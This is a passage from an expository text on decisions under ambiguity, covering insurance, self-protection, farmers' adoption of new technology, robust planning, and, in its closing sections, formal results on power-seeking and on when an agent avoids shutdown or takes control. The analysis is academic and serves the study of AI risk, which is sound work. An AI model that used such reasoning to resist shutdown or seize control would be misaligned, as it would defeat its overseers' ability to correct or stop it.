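| ln *c* | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| −1/*c* | −0.6% | +1.4% |

With utility −1/*c*, a household that trusts its 4 per cent return slowly spends down its wealth. One that plans for a zero return spends little enough that it would never run out at that return, and because it actually receives 4 per cent, its wealth grows without end. Wealth starts to grow instead of shrinking when the household cannot rule out a return below about 2.75 per cent. Distrust of the return makes no difference to spending with log utility, and it makes a household with square-root utility spend its wealth faster.

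This would be hard to sustain if everyone in an economy saved this way, because extra saving tends to lower the return on savings, and a low enough return would stop their wealth from growing. A single such saver among many other agents would not face this limit.

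## Insurance and prevention under ambiguity

Savings help after any kind of misfortune, but an agent that fears one particular loss can often prepare for it more cheaply. It can buy *market insurance*, paying a premium to someone who promises to compensate it. It can *self-insure* by spending money to make the loss smaller, as a warehouse owner does by fitting sprinklers. Or it can *self-protect* by spending money to make the loss less likely, for example by rewiring the building. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew these distinctions in 1972. Ambiguity can make an agent more willing to use one of these remedies and less willing to use another.

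Suppose a fire would cost a risk-neutral warehouse owner 100, and insurance against it costs 12. The cases below differ only in what the owner cannot rule out.

| Highest chance of fire | Lowest chance that the insurer pays | Worst expected cost without insurance | Worst expected cost with insurance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 12 | Decline |
| 20% | 100% | 20 | 12 | Buy |
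| 20% | 50% | 20 | 22 | Decline |
| 30% | 50% | 30 | 27 | Buy |

If *h̄* is the highest chance of fire, *r̄* the highest chance that the insurer fails to pay, and *L* the loss, the owner buys insurance when *h̄*(1 − *r̄*)*L* exceeds the premium. Doubt about the building makes insurance more attractive and doubt about the insurer makes it less so, as with the old and new tanks. An owner who thinks the chance of fire could be as high as 20 per cent will accept an insurer that might fail to pay as many as 40 per cent of claims.

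Sprinklers reduce the damage whether or not an insurer pays. Suppose they cost 8 and limit the damage to 40. An owner who is sure that the chance of fire is 10 per cent declines them, because the expected cost with them is 12. If the chance could be as high as 20 per cent, the worst expected cost with sprinklers is 16. Reliable insurance still costs less, at 12, but an owner who thinks the insurer may pay only half the time would choose the sprinklers.

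### Making a loss smaller or less likely

Whether a pessimistic owner will pay to make a fire less likely depends on how the prevention works. Suppose a fire would cost the owner 100 and rewiring costs 7. If rewiring cuts the chance of fire by 5 percentage points, whatever that chance is, it saves 5 on average and the owner declines. If it halves the chance, it saves 5 when the chance is 10 per cent and 10 when the chance is 20 per cent, so an owner who plans for 20 per cent rewires. If the owner cannot rule out that the new wiring is as dangerous as the old, the worst case is 20 per cent either way, and the owner would pay nothing for rewiring.

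In *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, Snow (2011) used the smooth model of ambiguity to study an agent that either suffers a loss or doesn't. He found that ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance, and that it also raises self-protection, assuming that prevention cuts every possible chance of loss by the same proportion, as when rewiring halves the chance.

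Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, allowed for more than two outcomes but assumed that the agent is unsure about the probability of only one of them. They showed that if this outcome is worse than the others taken together, an ambiguity-averse agent behaves like an ambiguity-neutral one that thinks the outcome more likely. This agent self-insures more. It self-protects less if prevention lowers every probability the agent considers possible by the same number of percentage points, the agent's risk aversion falls as it gets richer, and the outcome is bad enough. Any loss meets this last condition when the only possible outcomes are a loss and no loss.

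The fall in self-protection comes from risk aversion, so it doesn't occur with the risk-neutral owner. Suppose instead that the owner has log utility and 150, of which a fire would destroy 100. The formulas of Alary and colleagues give these prices.

| Chance of fire the owner plans for | Price the owner would pay for 1 extra unit of money after a fire | Price the owner would pay to take 1 percentage point off the chance of fire |
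|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 1.2 |

Taking one point off the chance of fire raises expected utility by the same amount in both rows. But the owner has to pay for prevention even if the fire happens, and a unit of money is worth three times as much to someone with 50 left as to someone with 150. So the more likely the fire seems, the more the owner minds spending the money. An owner who could pay a year earlier, out of income that the fire cannot affect, would pay the same price in both rows.

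Alary and colleagues also found that self-protection falls if prevention works least well in the scenarios where the loss is most likely, because effort then makes the agent less certain of the odds. Snow assumed that prevention works best in those scenarios, as when a measure halves the chance of fire and so removes the most percentage points where the chance is highest. This benefit is large enough to outweigh the higher cost of paying for prevention, so self-protection rises. The two results are consistent, and together they imply that a pessimist will want more of a safety measure known to work best in the worst conditions and less of one suspected of failing in them.

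### Which losses to insure

An agent can also choose which losses its policy covers. Kenneth Arrow showed that when the odds are known and the premium is proportional to the average payout, the best policy has a *deductible*, meaning the policyholder pays each loss up to a set amount and the insurer pays the rest. Alary and colleagues proved that this still holds if the agent is unsure of the odds of a loss but not of the odds of its size. Ambiguity aversion then lowers the deductible, so the agent buys more cover.

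If the agent is unsure how likely a large loss is, the best policy can change so that the agent bears less of a large loss than of a small one. In a numerical example by Alary and colleagues, an agent with wealth of 3 may lose nothing, 1 or 2. In one of its models the large loss never happens, and in another it happens half the time. The best policy pays 0.41 for the small loss and 1.63 for the large one, so the agent bears 0.59 of the small loss and 0.37 of the large one. Gollier's *Optimal insurance design of ambiguous risks* (2014) gives a general condition for such a "disappearing deductible", which is roughly that the agent can rank its models by how much weight they put on larger losses.

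Gollier also found that ambiguity aversion can reduce the amount of cover an agent wants. An invented example shows one way this can happen. A household with log utility has 100 and thinks it equally likely to lose 60 or nothing. A policy that pays 20 after a loss of 60 costs 11. The household buys it, because its position is then worth as much to it as a sure 66, up from a sure 63. Now suppose the household also considers it possible that it faces a certain loss of 40. In that case the policy would pay nothing and leave it with 49 instead of 60. A maximin household does not buy the policy, because the certain loss is its worst model with or without cover.

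How much an agent insures also affects how much it saves. In the thesis *Three Essays on Insurance Demand for Ambiguous Atemporal and Temporal Risks*, Ren studies people who face a future loss and can buy insurance only at a price above its average payout. Those who are averse to ambiguity buy more cover and save less than others, provided their aversion is slight and does not change with expected utility.

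### Insurers that may not pay

An unreliable insurance policy can leave its holder worse off than no policy, because the holder may pay the premium, suffer the loss and receive nothing. Biener, Landmann and Santana (2019), in *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*, tested how people respond to this possibility in an experiment with 816 villagers in the Philippines. Each person received 210 pesos and faced a 30 per cent chance of losing 150. Some could buy insurance for 60 pesos from an insurer that always paid valid claims, while others could buy it for 50 pesos from one that refused a tenth of them.

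The table below applies three standard utility functions to these stakes. For each one, the middle columns give the sure sum that a person with that utility function would value as much as each option.

| Utility | No insurance | Insurer always pays, premium 60 | Insurer refuses 10% of claims, premium 50 | Highest refusal rate at which the person pays 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* (risk-neutral) | 165 | 150 | 155.5 | Never buys |
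| ln *c* | 144 | 150 | 147 | 12.5% |
| −1/*c* | 120 | 150 | 110 | 7.4% |

The person with utility −1/*c* dislikes risk most and gains most from reliable insurance, but rejects a policy that the person with log utility would buy. After a loss, an insured person who gets no payment has only 10 pesos left, compared with 60 for an uninsured person, and someone very averse to risk cares most about that outcome. In *The demand for insurance under limited trust*, Dercon, Gunning and Zeitlin (2015) also found that, among Kenyan tea farmers who could buy health insurance, those who were more averse to risk bought less of it, as did those who trusted less.

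The last column also shows that a little doubt can stop a pessimist from buying. A maximin person with log utility buys if the refusal rate is certain to be 10 per cent, but not if it might be 13. In *Do You Trust Your Insurer?*, Peter and Ying use the smooth model to show that when people are unsure whether the insurer will pay, those more averse to ambiguity buy less cover. They also find that more ambiguity, or a more pessimistic belief, does not always reduce demand, and they give conditions under which it does.

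In the Philippine experiment, 87.9 per cent of people bought the reliable insurance and 70.7 per cent bought the policy with a known refusal rate of 10 per cent. For another group, an assistant set the insurer's refusal rate by blindly picking ten balls from a bag of 100, in which ten balls stood for a refused claim. The rate still averaged 10 per cent, but nobody knew their own insurer's rate, and 56.3 per cent bought insurance. Not knowing the rate therefore reduced purchases by 14.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the 17.1-point reduction from a known risk of refusal, though the 14.5-point estimate is less certain (p = 0.062).

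Biener and colleagues classed people as ambiguity-averse if they twice chose a lottery with known odds over one with unknown odds. Not knowing how often the insurer would refuse to pay cut purchases by 18.2 points in this group. The drop was smaller among everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the experimenters also said that the insurer might not want to pay, the difference was only just significant.

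The participants were also very pessimistic. Their best guess was that about 2.5 of the ten balls stood for a refused claim, when the average was one. None of the people in the table above would buy insurance at a refusal rate of 25 per cent. More than half of the participants bought it anyway, so these utility functions cannot describe everyone. In the first round, take-up was about 5 percentage points lower for each extra ball in people's highest plausible guess, while their best guess made no clear difference. Worst-case planners would behave like this, but the finding is only a correlation. Biener and colleagues show that an expected-utility maximiser who simply expects more refusals would make the same choices as an ambiguity-averse one.

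The effect of the unknown refusal rate did not shrink with experience over six rounds. People who had a claim refused raised their guesses of that rate, but they seemed to learn little from what happened to others in their group.

The possibility of receiving nothing seems to matter more to insurance buyers than the size of the payment. McIntosh, Povel and Sadoulet (2016), in *Utility, Risk, and Demand for Incomplete Insurance*, ran games about rainfall insurance with Guatemalan coffee farmers. Demand rose as losses became more severe, even though the payments covered a smaller share of them. Demand fell when a farmer could suffer a shock and receive no payment.

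### Farmers and remedies they do not trust

Rainfall insurance pays when a weather station records too little rain, whether or not the farmer's crop has failed. Insurers like it because they needn't inspect fields, but a farmer can lose a crop to pests or a local dry spell and get nothing. Bryan (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion Decreases the Impact of Partial Insurance*, argues that ambiguity-averse farmers struggle to judge whether such a policy reduces their risk. The problem is worst when the farmer is also trying an unfamiliar crop, because nobody can say how well the payments will match the failures. He tested this by comparing ambiguity-averse farmers with others in two randomised trials, in Malawi and Kenya, and found that the data from both fit his theory. He thinks the income farmers lose as a result may be substantial.

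The same behaviour can have other causes. *Insurance, credit, and technology adoption* describes a trial in which about 800 Malawian farmers were offered loans to buy improved maize and groundnut seed. Half of them could borrow only if they also bought rainfall insurance, at a price equal to its average payout. A third of the farmers offered the loan alone accepted it, and the share was 13 percentage points lower among those who had to insure. Distrust of the policy might explain the difference, but there is some evidence that the farmers didn't need insurance because the loan already protected them, since a lender could recover little from them after a failed harvest.

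Lwiza and Barkley (2025), in *Ambiguity aversion and the adoption of weather index-based insurance*, offered 291 coffee farmers in Uganda choices with real money at stake to measure their attitude to ambiguity and see whether they would take weather insurance. They classed 58 per cent as ambiguity-averse, and these farmers were less likely to insure. Fewer farmers insured as the rounds went on, and the decline was steepest among the ambiguity-averse.

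All these farmers knew their own risks better than they knew the insurance. Barham, Chavas and colleagues (2014) found the reverse in one case, reported in *The roles of risk and ambiguity in technology adoption*. They asked 191 farmers in Minnesota and Wisconsin when they had first planted genetically modified corn and soybeans. To measure ambiguity aversion, they had each farmer choose between a sure 10 dollars and a series of bets on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. In one game the farmer knew that half the chips were red, and in the other the mix was unknown. They classed farmers as ambiguity-averse if they were more cautious when the mix was unknown.

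Ambiguity aversion led farmers to adopt modified corn much sooner, but it did not speed up their adoption of modified soybeans. Barham and colleagues think this is because much of the modified corn kills insects such as the European corn borer, while the soybeans only tolerate weedkiller. Farmers can anticipate weeds, but they find insect outbreaks hard to predict. Insect-resistant corn works like self-insurance, since the farmer pays more for seed every year and loses less when there is an outbreak. Farmers in earlier focus groups described it as good insurance against corn borers, even after two years without any.

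This explanation is plausible, but the data do not test it directly. The survey did not ask which kind of modified corn the farmers had planted, and by 2010 about a third of Wisconsin's modified corn had no insect resistance. Only 123 farmers answered consistently enough for the researchers to measure their ambiguity aversion. The researchers measured it in 2010, up to fourteen years after some farmers had first planted the seed, so growing the crop may have changed their attitudes to ambiguity.

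Ross, Santos and Capon found in *Risk, ambiguity and the adoption of new technologies* that ambiguity aversion discourages farmers in Laos from adopting new methods. Together, these studies suggest that people who dislike ambiguity will pay for a remedy if they trust it and otherwise avoid it. Barham and colleagues point out that American farmers can learn about new seed from field trials, dealers and government advisers, so they have little reason to doubt it and can focus on how it controls insects. A farmer without that information may be more uncertain about the new seed than about insect damage, and keep planting the old kind.

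## Paying to take control of the environment

A farmer who plants insect-resistant corn pays for the protection every spring, but some agents can pay once to remove a danger permanently, as the factory in the opening example does when it buys its supplier. A pessimist still compares the worst case of each option, as with the two tanks, but a danger that returns every period counts for much more in that comparison.

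Suppose a workshop earns 1 per period and values income next period at 0.95 of income now. Its landlord may evict it at the end of any period, which would end the business. Call the chance of this, *h*, the *hazard*. If the workshop carries on, it earns 1 now and, with probability 1 − *h*, faces the same situation next period. The value *V* of carrying on therefore satisfies

$$V=1+0.95(1-h)V\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{1}{1-0.95(1-h)}$$

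With no hazard, *V* is 20. The workshop can also pay 2 to sue for a permanent right to stay. It wins with probability *p*, removing the hazard permanently, and otherwise loses everything immediately. Taking control this way is worth 20*p* − 2.

The owner's best guess is that *h* is 1 per cent and *p* is 80 per cent. Carrying on is then worth 16.8 and taking control 14, so an owner who trusts these figures carries on. If the owner cannot rule out a hazard of 5 per cent, carrying on is worth only 10.3 in the worst case, so a maximin owner sues for control, accepting a one-in-five chance of immediate ruin to avoid a danger that is probably small.

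Doubt about the lawsuit works in the other direction. The table shows the choice for several worst cases.

| Highest hazard | Value of carrying on | *p* is 80% (control is worth 14) | *p* may be 50% (control is worth 8) | *p* may be 40% (control is worth 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.8 | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| 5% | 10.3 | Take control | Carry on | Carry on |
| 10% | 6.9 | Take control | Take control | Carry on |

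In general, let β be the discount factor, *k* the cost of taking control, *h̄* the highest hazard that the agent cannot rule out and *p̲* the lowest chance of success. The agent takes control when

$$\frac{\underline p}{1-\beta}-k>\frac{1}{1-\beta(1-\bar h)}$$

With the figures above, the agent takes control once the hazard might exceed 2.3 per cent if *p* is 80 per cent, 7.9 per cent if *p* may be 50 per cent, and 12.3 per cent if it may be 40 per cent. If *p* is 80 per cent and the hazard is at least 1 per cent, an agent that minimised its greatest regret, meaning its shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, would not take control until the hazard might exceed about 4.1 per cent. If the agent takes control at all, it does so immediately. At a hazard of 5 per cent, suing now is worth 14, and waiting one period before suing is worth 13.6.

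### Why exposure adds up

The lawsuit can ruin the workshop only once, but the landlord can evict it in any period. If the eviction risk is 5 per cent a period, the chance that the workshop has closed passes 20 per cent in the fifth period and reaches 64 per cent after twenty. A small doubt about the eviction risk therefore lowers a plan's value much more than a small doubt about the lawsuit. Raising the eviction risk from 1 to 2 per cent a period takes 2.3 off the value of carrying on. The chance of winning the lawsuit would have to fall by about 12 percentage points to take the same amount off the value of suing.

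This difference is larger for more patient agents. The next table gives the lowest chance of success at which the agent takes control, with the cost of control still at 2.

| Discount factor | Value with no hazard | Value of carrying on at a 5% hazard | Lowest *p* if the hazard is 1% | Lowest *p* if the hazard may be 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 6.9 | Never takes control | 89% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10.3 | 94% | 61% |
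| 0.99 | 100 | 16.8 | 52% | 19% |

The most patient agent in the table would accept an 81 per cent chance of immediate ruin to escape a hazard that might be 5 per cent. It would also sue at the original figures, with *h* at 1 per cent and *p* at 80 per cent, even if it trusted them completely. So a long horizon can produce a takeover without any pessimism, and pessimism makes a takeover possible at shorter horizons. A fixed end date makes a takeover less likely. If the lease ends on a known date and the discount factor is 0.95, an owner who fears a 5 per cent hazard sues only if at least 25 periods remain, and one who fears 10 per cent sues only if at least 14 remain.

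These calculations assume the highest hazard in every period, so, as with the plant and its supplier, letting the adversary vary the hazard would not make them more pessimistic. That freedom can matter a great deal, however, when the ambiguity set links what happens in different states. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) gives the example of an agent that moves between two places and earns 1 for each period it stays put. The adversary sets the chance of going to each place, which must be the same wherever the agent is now. With a discount factor of 0.95, an adversary that must fix this chance permanently still leaves the agent with about 10 of a possible 20. An adversary that may change it every period can move the agent every time and leave it with nothing.

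Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that the usual robust methods assume everything goes as badly as possible at once, which rarely happens. They let the adversary depart from the reference model only a limited number of times. Suppose the hazard is normally 1 per cent but rises to 10 per cent in a bad period. Early losses hurt the workshop most, so the adversary uses its bad periods immediately. Carrying on is worth 15.4 with at most one bad period, 14.1 with two and 13.1 with three. An owner who values the lawsuit at 14 therefore carries on when planning for two bad periods but sues when planning for three. With no limit, carrying on would be worth 6.9.

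Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for choosing the limit. If each period independently has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, the formula allows for four bad periods in a hundred at 95 per cent confidence. Carrying on is then worth 12.2, so the owner sues. But an owner who planned for the average hazard, which is only 1.09 per cent, would value carrying on at 16.6. The limit reduces the pressure to take control, but the adversary still chooses when the bad periods come.

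Planners have a reason to accept rectangular sets despite their severity. According to *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019), the economists Epstein and Schneider showed in 2003 that worst-case planning stays consistent over time if the set is rectangular. If it isn't, the owner might make a plan today and want to abandon it next period, even though nothing unexpected had happened.

### When learning replaces control

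Each period of waiting exposes the workshop to eviction, but the owner may also learn how likely eviction is. Suppose the hazard is fixed at either 1 or 5 per cent, the lawsuit has an 80 per cent chance of success, and one period of waiting reveals the hazard exactly. The owner can then wait one period and sue only if the hazard turns out to be 5 per cent. This plan is worth 16.8 if the hazard is 1 per cent and 13.6 if it is 5 per cent.

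An expected-value owner would follow this plan unless at least 88 per cent sure that the hazard was high. If there were no prospect of learning more, that owner would sue when only 43 per cent sure. A maximin owner compares 13.6 with 14 and sues at once. In the worst case the hazard is 5 per cent, so the news would only confirm what the owner already planned for, as the inspector's report did in the tank example.

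A long enough record without evictions keeps this owner from suing, if the owner has it before choosing. If the hazard were above 2.3 per cent, a run of 132 periods without an eviction would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. An owner who excludes hazards on that basis would not sue after seeing such a record, which could also come from 132 similar tenants over a single period. If the lawsuit might have only a 50 per cent chance of success, 37 periods would be enough. But an owner who begins with no records and is free to sue does so in the first period, and so never collects any.

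Waiting is more attractive when the bad news about each option belongs to a different model. Suppose the owner considers two models possible:

- In one, the hazard is 10 per cent and the lawsuit has an 80 per cent chance of success, so carrying on is worth 6.9 and suing is worth 14.
- In the other, the hazard is 1 per cent and the lawsuit has a 50 per cent chance of success, so carrying on is worth 16.8 and suing is worth 8.

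An owner who must choose now, and cannot choose at random, sues, because suing is worth 8 in the worst case and carrying on is worth 6.9. If waiting one period would reveal the right model, waiting is worth at least 13, so the owner waits, and then sues only if the hazard is 10 per cent. The owner would wait up to 11 periods to learn which model is right.

A rectangular adversary that sees the owner's action removes this reason to wait. It can combine the 10 per cent hazard from the first model with the 50 per cent chance of success from the second, although neither model contains both. Suing is then worth 8 and waiting a period before suing is worth 7.8, so the owner sues immediately. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that an adversary free to respond to each action often has too much freedom and may break natural constraints of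 the environment. In its inventory example, the adversary may change the pattern of customer demand in response to the stock on the shelves, but not in response to the order the shop is placing.

Learning also requires the environment to stay the same. Grand-Clément describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. If the adversary must decide once which action is the good one, the agent can guess the first time and be right ever after. With a discount factor of 0.95, this yields about 9.3. If the adversary may switch the actions before every choice, the agent can learn nothing from the past, and the best it can do is toss a coin each time, which yields about 4.9. A tenant who thinks that the landlord's intentions could change overnight is in the same position as this second agent, and a long record without evictions gives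 that tenant no reason to drop the lawsuit.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reviews several attempts to build agents that learn how much pessimism they need. In one, by Lim and colleagues, the agent detects which states behave adversarially and updates its ambiguity set to match. Such an agent could learn to trust the landlord but not the weather, so it would have less reason to pay for control over everything.

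### What robust planners do in experiments

Experiments with robust planners usually measure how much reward the planners get, and rarely whether they act more boldly. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) is an exception. Hospitals can move patients from an ordinary ward to intensive care before their condition collapses. Patients moved only after a collapse tend to do worse, but intensive-care beds are scarce, so the hospital must decide how ill patients should be before moving them.

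Grand-Clément and colleagues used records of about 175,000 stays at 21 hospitals in Northern California to estimate how patients move between ten levels of severity. About 48 per cent of patients who deteriorated suddenly on the ward died, compared with an estimated 0.09 per cent of those whom doctors transferred early. The researchers compared a planner that treated the estimated transition probabilities as exact with planners that guarded against errors in them.

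The trusting planner transferred patients at level 6 or above, and the robust planner transferred them at level 5 or above. This raised the share of patients transferred across the whole hospital from about 10 per cent to about 27 per cent. The robust planner used the same threshold with all three ambiguity sets, so the experiment does not show it becoming steadily bolder as the set grows. Grand-Clément and colleagues also proved, under assumptions that their data satisfied, that the robust planner's threshold is never higher than the trusting planner's. The exact levels depend heavily on the values they assigned to outcomes such as recovery and death.

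The robust planner intervenes earlier because only the ward is uncertain in this model. A transfer has a known average value, like the project in Miao and Wang's first case.

When Grand-Clément and colleagues simulated the whole hospital, they found that planning for uncertainty could also lead it to intervene less. If managers want the lowest possible death rate while keeping average occupancy of the intensive-care unit below 72 per cent, and they trust the estimates, they transfer patients from level 5. In the worst case within the smallest ambiguity set, however, that policy fills 74 per cent of the beds. Managers who plan for that case transfer patients only from level 6, which keeps occupancy at 71.9 per cent. They are now uncertain about how transfers affect the unit as well as about what happens on the ward, so the cautious choice is to transfer fewer patients.

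The results also depended on how the adversary could vary the estimates. With the rectangular set, it could worsen each severity level separately. In that worst case, both deaths and bed use fell as the hospital went from transferring nobody early to transferring patients from level 8. Early transfers therefore seemed to have no drawback, whereas under the ordinary estimates they filled more beds. Grand-Clément and colleagues thought the rectangular set could be too conservative and found sets that link the levels more useful.

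In the simulation, drawing transition probabilities at random from within the confidence intervals moved the death rate less than 4 per cent from the original estimate, on average. The worst cases in the smallest ambiguity set raised it by 18 to 23 per cent, and those in the other two sets by 40 to 50 per cent. A worst-case planner therefore responds to errors that random sampling would rarely produce.

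Other experiments report how much performance robust planning loses and gains, but not what the planners did differently. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) compares a rectangular uncertainty set with a factor-based set, in which a few common factors drive all the transition probabilities. At one level of uncertainty, a policy that scored 100 under the reference model fell to 92 in the worst case of the factor-based set and to 89 in the worst case of the rectangular set. At a slightly higher level, planning against the rectangular set raised the worst case only from 85.5 to 86.6.

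Mannor and colleagues simulated a shop that orders stock each day for 100 days and occasionally faces a rush of 20 customers, twice the usual average. A planner that expected roughly the right number of rushes did about as well as one that knew how often they occurred. Planners that ignored rushes or expected one every day did worse. The results include the planners' earnings but not how much stock each held, so they do not show whether pessimism led to stockpiling.

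In *Robust Multiple Stopping* (2020), the holder of an option to buy or sell shares exercises it later as ambiguity increases. The paper's explanation is that departures from the reference model build up over time and may make the option more valuable at later dates. A maximin holder would give no weight to departures that help them, so this result does not show that pessimists delay.

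## Power-seeking arguments when the planner is pessimistic

For the workshop's owner, control of the premises was a way to protect income. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued much more generally, in his 2014 book on superintelligence, that whatever an agent wants, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its goals and has plenty of resources, so a very capable machine is likely to pursue these things. He called this *instrumental convergence*. Researchers have since turned parts of the argument into theorems, mostly about agents that judge each option by its expected utility under one model of the world. Only some of these theorems carry over to maximin planners.

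### Counting the goals that favour power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how much a state lets an agent achieve. They imagine many possible reward functions *R*, each of which assigns a reward to every state, and average the value that the best policy could obtain from the state onwards:

$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

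Here *D* is a probability distribution over reward functions, *V*\* is the value of the best policy and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the current state's reward, which the agent cannot change, and the fraction in front converts a lifetime total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of one half. If the agent can settle in whichever of two states it prefers, POWER is two thirds, and for *n* states it is *n*/(*n* + 1).

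These figures depend on *D*. If the only reward function in *D* rewards being shut down, then being shut down has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore want results that do not depend on the choice of *D*. They take a reward function and consider every version of it that reshuffles the same rewards among the states. An action "tends" to be optimal if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the alternative.

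The proof swaps rewards between states. Suppose a road forks. The left branch ends in one state that the agent can never leave, and the right branch leads to two states where it can settle. Whenever the rewards make left the best choice, swapping the left state's reward with that of a right-hand state makes right the best choice. Each assignment of rewards that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so left can't be the best choice under more assignments than right.

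This requires the right branch to contain a copy of everything the agent could do on the left. If the agent discounts the future, the timing has to match too, which few environments allow. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, only the places where it could end up need to match. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, and there are usually many other places to end up. So for most versions of any reward function, such an agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

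If neither branch contains a copy of the other, the theorem does not rank them. The rankings it does give cannot always be combined. Most versions may give a palace more POWER than a house, and most may give a house more than a cell, without a majority agreeing on both. An action that leads to a state with more POWER is also not guaranteed to be the best one in most cases. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only one third. The second action leads more directly to two of the same three destinations, so it is better for an agent that wants either of those two.

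Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover only finite, fully observable environments and exactly optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have. Their count also gives every permutation of a reward function the same weight, although designers try to choose good reward functions. They don't yet know when an agent that seeks POWER would take power from others.

### Swapping outcomes and swapping doubts

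The swap can work even if the agent is not optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if, whenever its settings lead it to choose from a small set of outcomes, some reshuffling of those settings leads it to choose from a larger set instead. If the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set.

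They prove this for any rule that depends only on the expected utility of each option. This covers agents that maximise expected utility, agents that minimise it, agents that accept any option that is good enough, and several kinds that choose partly at random. Maximin over a set of models is not among their examples and does not fit the general rule, because each option has a separate expected utility under each model. It also differs from minimising expected utility, because a minimiser seeks the worst outcome and a maximin agent guards against it.

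The swapping argument can still work for maximin if the agent's uncertainty is swapped along with the rewards. If the agent knows exactly as much about one branch as about its copy in the other, swapping the rewards also swaps the worst-case values, and the count of reward functions favoring each branch comes out as before. If it knows more about one branch than the other, the count can change or even reverse.

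Turner and Tadepalli illustrate their result with Pac-Man. Going left means running into a ghost, which ends the game, while going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Their agent gives utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in some order, which makes six possible goals. The table below adds pessimism to their example. An agent that distrusts a route gives a weight of 0.6 to an adversary who may send it to any of the three outcomes.

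| What the agent distrusts | Goals, out of six, for which it avoids the ghost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| All three routes equally | 4 |
| Only the routes to the fruit | 2 |
| Only the route to the ghost | 6 |

When the agent distrusts only the fruit routes, a cherry worth 10 has a worst-case value of 4, so the agent prefers a known death worth 5. Its choices change once the weight on the adversary passes one half. Pessimism can therefore change staying alive from the best choice for most goals to the best choice for only a minority, or make it the best choice for every goal. As with the two tanks, the direction of the effect depends on which option is uncertain.

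An agent's uncertainty is unlikely to be symmetrical in practice, because it knows more about the places it has been than the places it hasn't, even if the two are identical. Turner and Tadepalli come close to this point when they discuss training. They consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most of the treasure lies outside the first room. The early learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave that room, so no choice of rewards could have made it leave. Go-Explore, which explores much better, could go wherever the rewards were. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will usually be more retargetable, and so more prone to seek power.

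A pessimistic learner like Cohen and Hutter's might stay in the first room for a different reason, even if it knew how to open the door. If the room offers some reward and the ambiguity set includes a model in which leaving is fatal, no reward elsewhere would be large enough to make the learner leave. Such an agent would be capable but not easy to retarget, at least until a mentor went through the door unharmed.

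### When more options make things worse

An agent can always ignore an option that it doesn't want. Write *M* for the set of available plans and *C* for the ambiguity set. The agent's worst-case value is

$$V(M)=\max_{a\in M}\ \min_{P\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_P\left[u(a)\right]$$

Adding plans to *M* cannot lower this maximum as long as *C* stays the same, but it may not raise it either. Suppose an agent has a plan that is certain to be worth 60, and gains access to another that is worth 80 on its best guess and 50 in the worst case. An agent that trusts its best guess gains 20, while a maximin agent gains nothing. If having the new plan might also provoke a rival into cutting the old plan's value to 45, the maximin agent's best worst-case value falls from 60 to 50.

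More options can also bring more ways to fail. Suppose a patient agent can accept shutdown, which it understands completely, or stay on and settle in one of *n* places. The rewards for shutdown and for each place are again random numbers between 0 and 1. If the agent stays on, the adversary has a weight of ε and can send it to the worst of the *n* places. Averaged over all possible goals, the worst-case value of staying on is

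$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{n}{n+1}+\varepsilon\,\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This is a pessimist's version of POWER. In this example it is also the share of goals for which the agent avoids shutdown.

| Places where the agent could settle | Trusts its model | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 58% | 47% |
| 10 | 91% | 70% | 42% |
| 100 | 99% | 75% | 40% |

With moderate distrust, extra places still make the agent more likely to resist shutdown. Once ε passes one half, they make resistance less likely, because the adversary might send the agent to any of them. If a failure always led to the same place, extra places would make the agent more likely to resist at any ε below 1. At ε = 0.6, the three figures would then be 57, 66 and 70 per cent.

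An extra option can hurt a maximin agent even if it adds no new uncertainty. In the earlier urn example, between 30 and 70 of the 100 balls are black, and a person tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on. If the prize is worth 100, the bet is worth 50 in the worst case before the toss. Suppose someone offers to buy the bet for 40 after the coin lands. By then it is a bet on one colour, worth only 30 in the worst case, so the person sells. Someone who foresees this values the bet at 40 instead of 50, and would pay up to 10 to prevent the offer.

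This agent would pay to have fewer options, which is the opposite of seeking power, because the plan that looks best before the toss no longer looks best afterwards. An agent that could commit to keeping the bet would lose nothing by the offer. A rectangular ambiguity set would also remove the problem, but only by letting the adversary choose one urn after heads and another after tails, which makes the bet worth 30 from the start.

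### Agents with random desires

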